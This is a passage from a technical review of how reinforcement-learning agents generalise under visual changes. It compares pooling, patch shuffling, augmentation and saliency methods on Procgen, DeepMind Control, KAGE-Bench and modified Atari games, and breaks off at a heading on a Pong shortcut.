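| Dodgeball | No | 10.8 / 3.3 | 11.7 / 7.2 |
| Leaper | No | 7.1 / 6.5 | 9.9 / 9.2 |
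| StarPilot | No | 44.7 / 36.1 | 45.6 / 40.9 |
| Plunder | No | 8.9 / 6.1 | 6.8 / 5.4 |
| CaveFlyer | Yes | 7.8 / 5.5 | 6.6 / 5.0 |
| CoinRun | Yes | 10.0 / 9.0 | 9.9 / 9.1 |
| Jumper | Yes | 8.9 / 5.4 | 8.9 / 5.6 |
| Ninja | Yes | 9.6 / 6.5 | 8.0 / 5.8 |

They report that the generalisation gap shrank by 30% on average, but the mean of their per-game figures is 28%. The gap widened only on Leaper, from 0.6 to 0.7, where the training and test scores both rose. The test score improved on 13 games and fell on CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder.

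The gap is a poor measure of success on those three games. It shrank by 29% on Ninja and by 50% on Plunder, but only because the training score fell further than the test score. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that the agents had not finished learning.

The camera view may also explain some of the losses. Procgen researchers often rescale scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible result. On this scale, CLOP lowered the mean test score by 0.03 in the four games with a centred picture and raised it by 0.16 in the other twelve. The choice of α could explain part of that difference, because all four centred games used 0.3 and some of the others used more. But the eight other games that used 0.3 still gained 0.10 on average.

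This pattern makes sense if CLOP mainly discourages dependence on absolute position. When the player moves around the frame, a rule tied to one part of the screen may work on the training levels and fail on new ones. When the picture is centred on the player, such a rule can be correct on every level, because it describes where an object lies relative to the player. But four games are too few to be confident in this explanation, and CoinRun had little room to improve.

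CLOP had the best test score on 7 of the 16 games in a comparison with six methods developed for reinforcement learning. One of these, IDAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and the critic and trains the policy's features to ignore irrelevant details. IDAAC scored 23.3 on Plunder and CLOP scored 5.4, but the two methods were close on average across the other 15 games.

### Swaps over longer distances

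To find out which parts of CLOP matter, Bertoin and Rachelson trained agents with two altered versions of it. In one, a cell could swap with any other cell of the grid. In the other, each channel had its own swaps, so values from different places ended up together in one cell. On the games the paper highlights, both versions gave better test results than plain PPO but worse results than CLOP. CLOP beat both versions on ten of the 16 games. On BossFight, CoinRun and Heist, an altered version sometimes did slightly better, and Bertoin and Rachelson draw no conclusion from the three games where PPO beat CLOP.

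Long-distance swaps remove much more of the layout than local ones, so it is surprising that they help at all. However, with α = 0.3, about 52% of the cells are not swapped, so the agent trained on maps with about half their contents still in place and never had to play from a fully shuffled grid. Local swaps leave nearly the same share of cells in place, which makes the comparison fairly clean because the two methods differ mainly in how far the cells move.

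The better results with local swaps suggest that the rough position of features is useful for playing new levels. It is less clear why long-distance swaps also beat plain PPO. The exact positions PPO learned to use may often have been misleading on new levels, or the swaps may have helped as training noise ordinarily does, by making individual examples harder to memorise.

Results from image classification support the second explanation. CLOP raised accuracy from 74.7% to 83.8% on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, but only from 71.6% to 71.75% on the full ImageNet. Bertoin and Rachelson conclude that the method helps most when training data are scarce. Two hundred levels may also be scarce data for a game, so CLOP could help there even if absolute position were not the main problem.

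The layer sizes in the Impala-CNN imply that each cell of the final grid depends on a window more than 130 pixels wide. This is larger than the whole screen, so in principle a cell in one corner can respond to an object in the opposite corner. Distant pixels usually have little influence, but a single cell can still encode the relative positions of several objects, and swapping it with a neighbour moves this information without destroying it.

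Bertoin and Rachelson did not test their trained agents on swapped maps or shuffled screens. Such a test would show whether CLOP agents depend less on each cell's position than PPO agents do.

### What averaging removes

Global average pooling goes further than CLOP, because it applies at test time as well as in training. For a feature map F with height H, width W and several channels, the output for channel c is

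g_c = (1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ F_ijc.

The sum runs over all rows i and columns j, so the order of the cells has no effect. A 2 by 2 map with one channel shows how this differs from flattening. Suppose the channel responds to an enemy with a value of 4, and one unit in the dense layer has the weights 2, 0, 0 and −1.

| Enemy in | Flattened list | Output of the dense unit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left cell | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1 |
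| Bottom right cell | 0, 0, 0, 4 | −4 | 1 |

After averaging, the dense layer only receives the information that there is an enemy somewhere.

Averaging the feature maps doesn't make the whole network insensitive to shuffled input patches, because the convolutional layers process the image first. Suppose a row of four pixels, 0 1 1 0, is cut into two patches of two pixels. A filter adds each pair of neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. Its outputs are 0, 1 and 0, which average 1/3. Swapping the patches turns the row into 1 0 0 1, and every output becomes 0. The average drops to 0 even though each patch is intact, because the filter had responded to the two adjacent 1s on either side of the border between the patches.

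An agent with average pooling should still do badly on a shuffled screen, because the final features can describe the arrangement of the scene even though pooling discards where they occur. For instance, a network could learn a channel that responds to "enemy directly above the player", and the average of this channel would be useful for choosing an action.

### Impoola and shifted fish

Trumpp and colleagues were testing a method that removes weights from a network during training. A programming mistake made it remove them only from the layer after flattening, and the agent still played well with a tiny fraction of that layer left. This led them to replace the flattening step of the Impala-CNN with global average pooling, and they called the result Impoola-CNN.

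With twice the standard number of channels, the network that flattens its feature map has 1,441,680 weights, and the one that pools it has 409,488. Pooling reduces the share of weights in the layer after the feature map from 73% to 4%. Among networks of several widths trained on Procgen with PPO, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest flattened one, with 35% fewer weights.

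They also measured how much the agents' actions depend on absolute position, using a version of the shifted-screen test on Bigfish. The game's program can draw the fish and the background separately, which allowed them to move all the fish together by up to 8 pixels in each direction while the background stayed still. They kept the player near the middle of the screen and left a border free of fish, so that no fish left the frame. The fish therefore kept their arrangement relative to each other, and the shift left no empty strip at the edge. For each shift they computed

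s = Σₐ |p(a | original) − p(a | shifted)|,

where p is the probability that the agent gives to action a. The score is 0 if the shift changes nothing and 2 if the agent switches completely to other actions.

In coloured maps of the scores, the flattened network's actions change substantially with the shift, while the pooled network's stay fairly stable. Pooling each channel to a 2 by 2 grid, which keeps a rough record of position, gives more sensitivity than averaging it to a single value. So does taking the maximum of each channel, even though the maximum also ignores cell order. These results are direct evidence that pooling reduces dependence on absolute position, but they cover only one game.

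Pooling does not completely remove the dependence on position. Position information from zero padding can survive pooling, and downsampling between layers can change the features when an object moves by a few pixels.

For the other games, the only evidence is scores. The pooled network's advantage was largest in games where the player moves around the frame. In CoinRun and Ninja, the flattened network scored higher on the easy setting, especially early in training, as would be expected if absolute position is useful when the picture is centred on the player. The flattened network had no advantage in CaveFlyer, which doesn't fit this explanation. On the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, the pooled network finished ahead in the centred games too. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that position information helps the flattened network learn faster at first in these games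 but later leads to overfitting.

CLOP shows a similar split between centred and other games, which makes the position-based explanation more plausible. CLOP neither adds nor removes network weights, so a smaller dense layer can't explain its pattern.

### The size of the dense layer

Sokar and Castro explain the benefit of pooling differently. They studied why reinforcement-learning networks often get worse as they get larger, and traced the problem to the connection between the feature map and the first dense layer. Enlarging only that dense layer lowered scores about as much as adding the same number of weights across the whole network. They argue that the connection should be small and well structured, and that pooling is a simple way to achieve this.

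Most of the experiments use Rainbow, an agent that estimates future rewards like the original Atari agent but adds several improvements. It trained on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps, with five runs per game. Pooling improved scores at every network width tested, and also on the full set of 60 games. It also helped when the network had another dense layer, which made the flattened network worse.

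The Atari agents trained and scored on the same games, so these results can't come from better generalisation to new levels. Trumpp and colleagues found something similar on Procgen. The pooled network still did better when they trained on the full range of levels, which removes the distinction between training and test levels. Some of the benefit must therefore come from learning the game itself better.

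Pruning also tests the explanation based on size. Sokar and Castro removed 90% of the weights in the dense layer of an enlarged network, which also improved its scores. Pruning only that layer worked better than pruning the whole network. Each remaining weight still belonged to a particular cell of the feature map, so the pruned network could still use absolute position. This shows that a flattened network can improve without becoming insensitive to the order of cells.

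Size doesn't fully explain the results either. In Sokar and Castro's comparison, pooling beat pruning, and averaging each channel beat taking its maximum. Averaging and taking the maximum pass on the same number of values, need the same number of weights and ignore cell order equally. Sokar and Castro suggest that the average retains more information because it reflects every cell, while the maximum reflects only one. Trumpp and colleagues found no benefit from pruning on Procgen with PPO, although they pruned the whole network.

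Both teams also looked for neurons whose output stays close to zero, a sign that part of the network has stopped learning. Sokar and Castro found most of them in the dense layer of the enlarged network, and fewer with pooling. In Trumpp and colleagues' agents, the dense layer ended up with the same share of inactive neurons with flattening as with pooling, but in the second convolutional layer the share rose during training with flattening and fell with pooling. The two studies used different agents and network sizes, but both suggest that pooling helps the network learn.

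Sokar and Castro also show example saliency maps, in which the flattened network's map highlights irrelevant background and the pooled network's highlights relevant objects. This is weak evidence that pooling reduces reliance on backgrounds, because Bertoin and Rachelson found that plain PPO agents on Procgen also had sharply focused maps, despite their lower scores.

Giving Impoola two extra input channels, containing each pixel's row and column number, could show whether pooling's effect comes mainly from losing position or from shrinking the dense layer. At twice the standard width, the first layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so the channels would add 2 × 9 × 32 = 576 weights, about 0.1% of the total. The network could then easily learn features such as "enemy near the top", which survive averaging. If test scores fell in games like Bigfish and rose in Ninja, the loss of position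 would explain much of pooling's effect. If they barely changed, the smaller dense layer would be the more likely cause.

### Keeping the cells separate

An earlier Atari study, *Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. It argues that a network should preserve the spatial structure of the feature map. The study examined SoftMoE, which replaces the first dense layer with several small networks called experts. SoftMoE splits the feature map into tokens, normally one per cell, and gives each expert weighted averages of them. It had let larger networks score higher, and researchers had credited the experts. Sokar and colleagues found that a single expert of matching size did almost as well, so the tokens seemed to matter more than having several experts.

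To test this without experts, they changed an ordinary network to apply the same dense layer to each cell separately, then sum or average the results before the final layer. This change alone could improve scores significantly, although the effect varied with the encoder and the choice of sum or average.

This modified network keeps the cells separate one layer longer than average pooling does, but it still ignores their order. It preserves information about which features occur together. Suppose one channel detects the ball and another the paddle, and the map has only two cells. In each cell, a dense unit adds the two channels' values, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0.

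| Screen | Cell 1 (ball, paddle) | Cell 2 (ball, paddle) | Averaging first, then the unit | The unit first, then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball beside paddle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ball far from paddle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the network averages first, both screens give the values 0.5 and 0.5, so every later layer produces the same output for both. If it applies the dense unit to each cell first, the screens give different results. Swapping the two cells doesn't change the output in either design, so the benefit of processing cells separately is not evidence that absolute position helps.

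Sokar and colleagues also compared several ways of forming tokens for a single-expert SoftMoE. Using one token per cell worked best, and averaging small blocks of cells first was nearly as good. Using one token per channel, containing that channel's values at all positions, did worse. Applying a fixed permutation to the encoder's output before forming the tokens scored lowest. They conclude that it is important to maintain the spatial structure.

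The permutation result probably shows only that features from the same place should stay together, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing where that place is. A permutation that stays fixed throughout training only relabels the positions, and later layers can learn the new labels as easily as the old ones. If the permutation had moved whole cells, each token would have kept its content, and scores should hardly have changed. The drop in scores suggests that it scattered each cell's values over several tokens, so that a token mixed features from unrelated places. CLOP agents also did worse when each channel had its own swaps, which supports the same conclusion.

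Sokar and Castro later found that plain average pooling beat the single-expert SoftMoE on Atari. Good scores there therefore don't require information about which features share a cell, perhaps because the convolutional layers can combine the features before pooling.

### Patch features for robot arms

Pooling does much worse in some robot tasks. *Patch Policy* (2026) describes policies trained by behaviour cloning on the output of a pretrained vision transformer whose weights were kept fixed. Each policy received either one vector per image patch or the average of these vectors. The team tested two existing policy designs, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, on four simulated tasks.

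| Task and measure | VQ-BeT, averaged / patches | Diffusion Policy, averaged / patches |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (share of target covered) | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| LIBERO Goal (success rate) | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| BlockPush (objects placed) | 0.84 / 1.68 | 1.34 / 1.65 |
| Cube (objects placed) | 0.25 / 1.68 | 0.21 / 1.73 |

Separate patch features worked far better than averaged ones on Cube and clearly better on BlockPush, both of which require placing several objects. On LIBERO Goal, the two worked equally well.

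On a real robot arm, the team compared patches with the transformer's class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. In 20 trials per task, the robot fully inserted a cable 14 times with patches and 12 times with the class token. It put away three pens 17 times with patches and 13 with the class token, and hung up a tool 18 times versus 14. Each task had too few trials to show a reliable difference on its own, but the totals of 49 successes out of 60 with patches and 39 with the class token make a real advantage for patches likely.

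Network size is a poor explanation for these gains. The team reports that the trainable part of VQ-BeT has 29.5 million weights with patch features from DINOv2, a pretrained transformer, and 28.8 million with pooled features from a ResNet. That increase is far too small to explain the gains on Cube. The averaged vector probably lacks information that the policy needs, such as the exact position of each object.

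Pooling fails here but helps on Procgen, possibly in part because the robot's image encoder can't adapt. A Procgen agent trains its convolutional layers together with the pooling step, so they can learn features that remain useful after averaging. The robot policy uses features learned on another task, and averaging them may erase small differences in position. The tasks also require different levels of precision. The robot has to insert the cable into its socket with a tolerance of about 2 millimetres, whereas a Procgen agent only chooses between 15 actions.

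*Patch Policy* also tests how much spatial detail the policy needs. The team trained a small convolutional network to compress the 256 patch vectors into fewer before they reached the policy. On Push-T, the score fell from 0.69 with all 256 vectors to 0.52 with 64, 0.53 with 16, 0.51 with 4 and 0.48 with 1. The team concludes that fine spatial detail is crucial for precise control. But most of the loss came with the first reduction, even though 64 vectors in an 8 by 8 grid still describe the layout far better than a single one. The compression may have damaged the features in some other way, or Push-T may depend on details smaller than that grid's cells.

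The policy adds a learned position code to each patch vector, so it can use absolute position, relative arrangement and the detailed content of each patch. Averaging disturbs all three at once, so the comparison between patches and averages also doesn't separate their effects. Shuffling the patch vectors while leaving the position codes in place would test whether the policy needs to know where each patch lies, but as with any shuffle of an encoder's output, the vectors might still contain information about the original layout.

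## Benchmarks that change backgrounds and colours

Larger benchmarks use many more backgrounds than the four CarRacing pictures, and some change colours, lighting and scenery separately. Policies trained in one plain scene usually do badly on them. In several of the training scenes the background never changes, so it contains no information that a policy could rely on. Poor results after training in those scenes therefore don't show that the policy relied on the background.

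### The DeepMind Control tests

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated bodies with simple tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk or swinging up a pole on a cart. An episode can earn at most 1,000 points. Hansen and Wang built a generalisation benchmark on it in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2021). A policy trains in the standard scene, then plays in altered scenes without further training:

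- "Color hard" gives the robot, the floor and the background random colours.
- "Video easy" replaces part of the background with a natural video and leaves the floor.
- "Video hard" replaces the floor as well, so only the robot and the objects it handles remain.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used training method with no special protection against visual changes. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) compare it with SCPL, their own method designed to withstand such changes. Each cell gives the mean score over three training runs, with SAC first and SCPL second.

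| Task | Color hard | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 423 / 960 | 351 / 968 | 225 / 953 |
| Walker, walk | 255 / 939 | 228 / 941 | 104 / 818 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 615 / 857 | 359 / 814 | 174 / 675 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 391 / 966 | 338 / 963 | 196 / 924 |
| Finger, spin | 373 / 929 | 260 / 963 | 26 / 897 |
| Mean | 411 / 930 | 307 / 930 | 145 / 853 |

SAC scores lowest on video hard in every task. The difference is most extreme when a finger must keep a hinged body spinning, where SAC scores 373 with random colours and 26 with a full video background. (The paper prints 300 for SAC's mean on video easy, but the five scores average 307.)

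Video hard may not be an entirely fair test for the walker, because the video removes the floor. The camera follows the walker, so the floor's movement in the picture is a cue to the walker's speed. But SCPL still scores 818 on walking, so the remaining picture contains most of what the task requires. The floor should matter even less in the cartpole, cup and finger tasks, where the camera doesn't move, and SAC does very badly there too.

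Unprotected agents that plan ahead have the same weakness. TD-MPC2 turns each image into a compact code, learns to predict how the code will change, and uses these predictions to choose actions. In tests reported in *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), TD-MPC2's normalised score was only about 0.32 with strongly changed background colours and 0.05 with video over the whole background.

Park and colleagues argue that planning makes the problem worse because an error in the initial encoding grows with each predicted step, but their scores only weakly support this. Averaged over seven kinds of visual change, TD-MPC2 scored 599 on the Control Suite, while DrQ-v2, a standard method without planning, scored 626. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the two scored almost the same, at 40 and 41. So most of the damage probably occurs when the encoder processes the image, before any planning.

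### What the remedies repair

Methods that raise these scores can help explain why unprotected policies fail. The next table gives mean scores on video hard from *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025). SVEA, SGQN and Dr. G train only in the plain scene, while SCMA also trains in the altered scenes. Sun and colleagues report identical scores for SVEA and SGQN, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about those methods.

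| Task | SVEA | SGQN | Dr. G | SCMA | SCMA without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 747 | 851 | – | 953 | 328 |
| Walker, walk | 385 | 739 | 782 | 722 | 129 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 401 | 544 | 545 | 773 | 145 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 498 | 782 | 635 | 809 | 215 |
| Finger, spin | 307 | 822 | – | 948 | 769 |
| Mean | 468 | 748 | – | 841 | 317 |

For each training image s, SVEA makes an altered copy s′ and trains Q, the network's estimate of future reward, towards the same target y for both, by reducing (Q(s, a) − y)² + (Q(s′, a) − y)². Two common ways to alter an image are a random filter, as in NetRand, and a blend with an unrelated photograph. SVEA averages 895 on color hard and 848 on video easy, far above SAC. The altered benchmark scenes therefore still contain what the tasks require, and SAC scored lower mainly because it had not trained on visually varied images.

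However, the changes used in training often resemble those in the test. Sun and colleagues trained SCPL with random filters for color hard and with blended photographs for the two video tests. Its high scores show that a policy can learn to ignore a kind of change it was trained on, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle changes that nobody anticipated.

Park and colleagues' method, VIGOR, adds similar training to TD-MPC2 by blending photographs into half of the images in each batch. A prediction loss trains the model to predict the codes of later frames without the photograph from the code of a blended image. An encoder loss pulls together the codes of the same frame with and without the blend. On two Control Suite tasks, the average score over all seven kinds of change was 822 with both losses, 770 without the encoder loss, 734 without the prediction loss and 626 without either.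 Blending photographs into every image reduced the score to 516, so the model also needs nearly unaltered images to learn the task well.

VIGOR was the best or nearly the best method on every kind of change except video backgrounds. SimGRL, which blends pictures into all its training images, had the highest score on the hard version of the video-background test. This again suggests that how closely the training images match the test images matters.

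Dr. G, which Jeongsoo Ha and colleagues presented in 2023, builds on Dreamer, another method that learns a model of the environment. It makes two altered versions of every image and trains the encoder to give them similar codes, while keeping the codes of other images apart. It matches predicted codes with real ones in the same way, and also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next. Dr. G scores high on video hard, but in Park and colleagues' tests on a wider set of changes, it averaged 624, compared with 635 for DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer without this added training. Gains on background tests may therefore not carry over to changes in lighting or camera position, though the comparison is uncertain because the two methods use different versions of Dreamer.

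SGQN and SCPL use saliency maps during training. SCPL computes the gradient ∂Q/∂s, which measures how sensitive the value estimate Q is to each pixel. It keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, blacks out the rest to produce ŝ, and reduces (Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a))². This trains the network to reach the same estimate from the pixels it is most sensitive to, but the loss contains no information about where the robot is.

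Adding SCPL's value training, which combines altered images with this saliency loss, raised SAC's mean on video hard from 145 to 733. SVEA, which also trains on altered images but has no saliency loss, reached 468. The saliency loss probably explains much of the difference between SCPL's value training and SVEA, which suggests that much of the harm came from many background pixels that each had a small influence.

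A further loss term, which keeps the action probabilities similar for original and altered images, raised the mean to 819. Sun and colleagues justify it with a theorem that bounds the lost reward by 2εγα²/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest change in the action probabilities, ε is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and γ is the discount factor. The theorem can't hold in general, because its bound shrinks to zero as γ does, yet a policy that chooses a bad action in a one-step task still loses reward. A standard argument gives a bound of 2εα/(1 − γ). This bound also shrinks when the action probabilities change less, so the reason for adding the loss term still holds.

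Zhou and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and clean its input. Their method, SCMA, trains a network to turn altered images into plain ones without matching pairs to learn from. A model trained earlier in the plain scene predicts what the scene should look like after a series of actions, and the cleaned images must fit these predictions. They must also retain enough information to reconstruct the altered images and predict the rewards.

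SCMA averaged 841 on video hard after up to 400,000 steps of practice in the altered scenes, using a Dreamer policy whose weights had not changed. The policy could evidently still do the tasks when given suitable images. This result doesn't show whether the policy had relied on the background, because the cleaning network restores the old background along with the robot.

Without rewards, SCMA's mean dropped to 317. Zhou and colleagues note that images alone may not determine which altered image matches which plain one. If plain images A and B are equally likely after the same actions, swapping their altered versions produces the same data. Rewards can distinguish such cases, and training with them also makes the network more likely to preserve small but essential objects such as the ball and the pole. Object size doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because the score on the walker task,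 where the body is large, fell by about as many points as the scores on the ball and pole tasks.

### KAGE-Bench: one visual property at a time

A video background changes colour, brightness, detail and motion all at once. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple platform game in which the player runs and jumps to the right. They can change one visual property without changing the rules, rewards or physics. They trained PPO agents with convolutional networks on single colour frames of 128 by 128 pixels, and tested 34 pairs of training and test settings with ten runs per pair. They sorted the pairs into six groups, which they call axes.

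| Axis | Success rate, training / test | Relative loss of success | Relative loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (such as hue, brightness or noise) | 0.83 / 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 / 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout (platform colour) | 0.86 / 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 0.90 / 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors (extra figures or shapes) | 0.81 / 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
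| Player's appearance | 0.76 / 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Filters reduced the success rate most, but backgrounds reduced distance and reward most. The rankings differ because an attempt succeeds only if the player covers 490 units, and an optimal run covers about 500. With all colour removed, agents still covered 436 units, compared with 499 in training, but their success rate fell from 100% to 2%.

For comparison, a rule that always runs right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time without using the screen, though it earns a very poor reward because jumping is penalised. On five of the six axes, the trained agents succeeded less often than this in the test. An agent that has learned to jump sparingly is more likely to fail if the altered image makes it miss a jump. The true losses may be somewhat larger than those in the table, because Cherepanov and colleagues record each run's best test result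 from any point in training.

Background effects survive isolation, but they depend heavily on the training background:

| Training background | Test background | Success rate, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 / 0.01 |
| Black | Purple | 0.90 / 0.07 |
| Black | 128 pictures | 0.90 / 0.06 |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80 / 0.65 |
| One picture | Another picture | 0.94 / 0.85 |
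| Three pictures | Another picture | 0.77 / 0.78 |

Agents lost between 92% and 99% of their success in the five pairs with a black training background, but at most 19% in the other five background pairs. The axis average of 53% is therefore not typical of either group, and a different mix of pairs would have changed where backgrounds rank among the axes. Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating the order of the axes as universal.

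These agents evidently depended more on colour than on fine detail. Pixelation removes fine detail but keeps most of the colour, and it reduced success the least of any filter, by 34%. Removing colour or rotating every hue by 180 degrees preserves the position of every object, but each reduced success by at least 98%.

Lighting was also the main problem in a driving test by Sun and colleagues in the simulator CARLA. Their SAC agent trained at noon in clear weather, where it drove an average distance of 472 without a collision. It averaged 468 in wet conditions and 306 in heavy rain, both at noon, but between 23 and 45 in the three sunset conditions.

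In KAGE-Bench, covering parts of the training images with coloured rectangles helped on seven of the eight hardest pairs, although success still fell by 97% under the hue rotation. Agents trained on randomly cropped and resized images never learned the game. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that an agent needs the absolute positions of the player and obstacles on the screen to time its jumps. But resizing also changes how many pixels a jump covers, so the loss of a fixed scale could also explain the failure.

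### The area of a change

A colour change might reduce success more when it covers more of the screen, because it alters more of the network's input. KAGE-Bench gives this idea some support. Recolouring a round player from teal to pink reduced success by 14%, recolouring the platforms from cyan to red reduced it by 63%, and changing the background from black to purple reduced it by 92%. The player presumably covers the least of the screen and the background the most. But area can't explain everything, because swapping one background picture for another changes as much of the screen as turning black to purple, and it reduced success by only 10%.

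A simplified network shows how background area and training experience could both affect how much a new colour changes a policy's output. Suppose the n background cells of the feature map have values xᵢ and contribute Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ to an output. If the xᵢ never change in training, this sum is constant, and the rest of the network can compensate for it whatever the weights are. A new colour that raises every xᵢ by δ then shifts the output by δ Σᵢ wᵢ. This shift grows in proportion to n if the weights are similar, and typically in proportion to √n if they have random signs. When the background varies during training, such shifts lower the reward, so training favours smaller shifts.

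The purple background might also have made the player or the platforms harder to see. Changing only a background patch no larger than the player from black to purple would test the explanation based on area.

Saliency-guided training doesn't reliably protect against changes to large surfaces such as a table. Sun and colleagues tested three simulated arm tasks with new background colours and table textures. The mean score of SGQN, which uses saliency-guided training, fell from 77 to 37, while SVEA's fell from 66 to 49, even though SGQN had done much better than SVEA on video hard.

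### Reliance on the background or a disrupted encoder

A lower score with a new background shows that the policy acts differently in the same situations. Cherepanov and colleagues express this as a formula. If the visual setting ξ produces image o in state s with probability O_ξ(o | s), the policy's effective behaviour in that state is

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s).

The rules and rewards don't depend on ξ, so any difference in score must come from a difference in π_ξ. The benchmark can therefore identify which visual change lowered the score, but it can't show by itself whether the policy had used the old background to choose its actions or the new one disrupted an encoder that had never processed anything like it.

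The black background in KAGE-Bench helps to separate these explanations. It looks the same in every state, so a policy can't use it as a shortcut to work out where the player is or what it should do. The same is true of the backgrounds in the Control Suite tasks with a fixed camera. Policies trained on these backgrounds still show observational overfitting in Song and colleagues' sense, but the more likely cause is unfamiliar input. A network trained on a black background might, for example, respond to anything bright as if it were an object.

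A picture, by contrast, can scroll as the player advances, so a policy could use it to track progress, as with the clouds in *Sonic*. Yet agents trained with one picture lost only 10% of their success when another replaced it. In this game, the large losses occurred where the background had been uninformative, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the agents relied on background cues.

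To examine the encoder more directly, Sun and colleagues also combined 20 robot movements with 40 video backgrounds each and plotted the resulting codes and actions in two dimensions. SCPL's points formed a separate group for each movement, whatever the background. With the older methods, the actions for different movements overlapped much more. Park and colleagues found a similar scattering in TD-MPC2's codes when the background colour changed. Such plots can distort distances, but they suggest that a new background can affect a code as much as a different movement does.

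Saliency maps support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In Sun and colleagues' examples, the older methods' maps roughly cover the relevant parts of the plain scene but shift to other regions when a video appears. The plain-scene map is the better guide to what the policy used in training, because a highlighted piece of video shows only that the network is sensitive to it now.

The accuracy of the maps is also an uncertain guide to performance. Sun and colleagues compared each method's maps on video hard with the regions that matter for the task, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. SVEA and SGQN had almost the same F1 scores, 0.462 and 0.463, but their mean returns were 468 and 748. SCPL had the highest F1 score, 0.566, and the highest mean return, 853. Another measure of map accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, ranks the three methods in the same order as their returns,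 but three methods are too few to establish a relationship.

A more direct test of reliance would show the policy familiar backgrounds at the wrong moments. In a game with a scrolling background, the experimenter could keep the player at one point in the level but show the background from a different point. Each part of the image would look as it did in training, so the encoder should still be able to process it. A policy that used the background to track its progress would act as if the player were somewhere else in the level.

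## Changed and shifted Atari games

New backgrounds and filters change how a game looks, but not its objects or rules. HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, can change those too. It can recolour a boxer, stop the traffic on a road or freeze an opponent's paddle during a rally. Freezing the paddle exposes a shortcut that changing the background would not, in which the policy relies on the arrangement of the wrong game objects.

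### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers can't edit it directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead overwrites values in the console's working memory while a game is running. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' speeds. *Pong* stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, but the game recalculates one of them at every step, so only a change to the other affects how the opponent moves.

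The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Some change only colours, while others remove dangers, alter the rewards or change how objects move. Only the colour variants are directly comparable to image perturbations, because they leave the game itself unchanged. When a variant changes how objects behave, a lower score may have nothing to do with how the policy processes images.

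### Simpler games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari to test whether trained agents had learned the intended task. They argue that if an agent fails on a version of a game that people find easier, it had been choosing good actions for the wrong reasons. Failure on a harder version would be weaker evidence of this, because the added difficulty could be the cause.

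The agents tested were PPO, four that estimate future rewards (DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN), and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel and uses a larger network. They had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. They then played 17 games and 32 variants without retraining, for 30 episodes per version.

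The study measures the relative change in performance as

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and the variant, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A value of −100% means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play.

For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original followed by one variant, for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents did much worse on most. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 games.

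The comparison probably overstates how well people adapt. They always played the variant last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and they could keep learning during the 15 minutes of play while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The metric can also turn small differences into large percentages. In *Boxing*, people's average score rose from −2.8 to −0.9 when their boxer turned red. That counts as an improvement of about 53%, although random play scored higher than people in both versions.

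Making a game easier for people can make it harder for an agent to learn. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. With the monkeys and their coconuts removed, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, but PPO's fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent had learned to earn points by punching monkeys rather than by reaching the joey. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents trained on the version without dangers also scored 0. The original agent's drop to 0 shows that it wasn't scoring in the intended way, but doesn't show which visual cues it used.

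### The Pong shortcut

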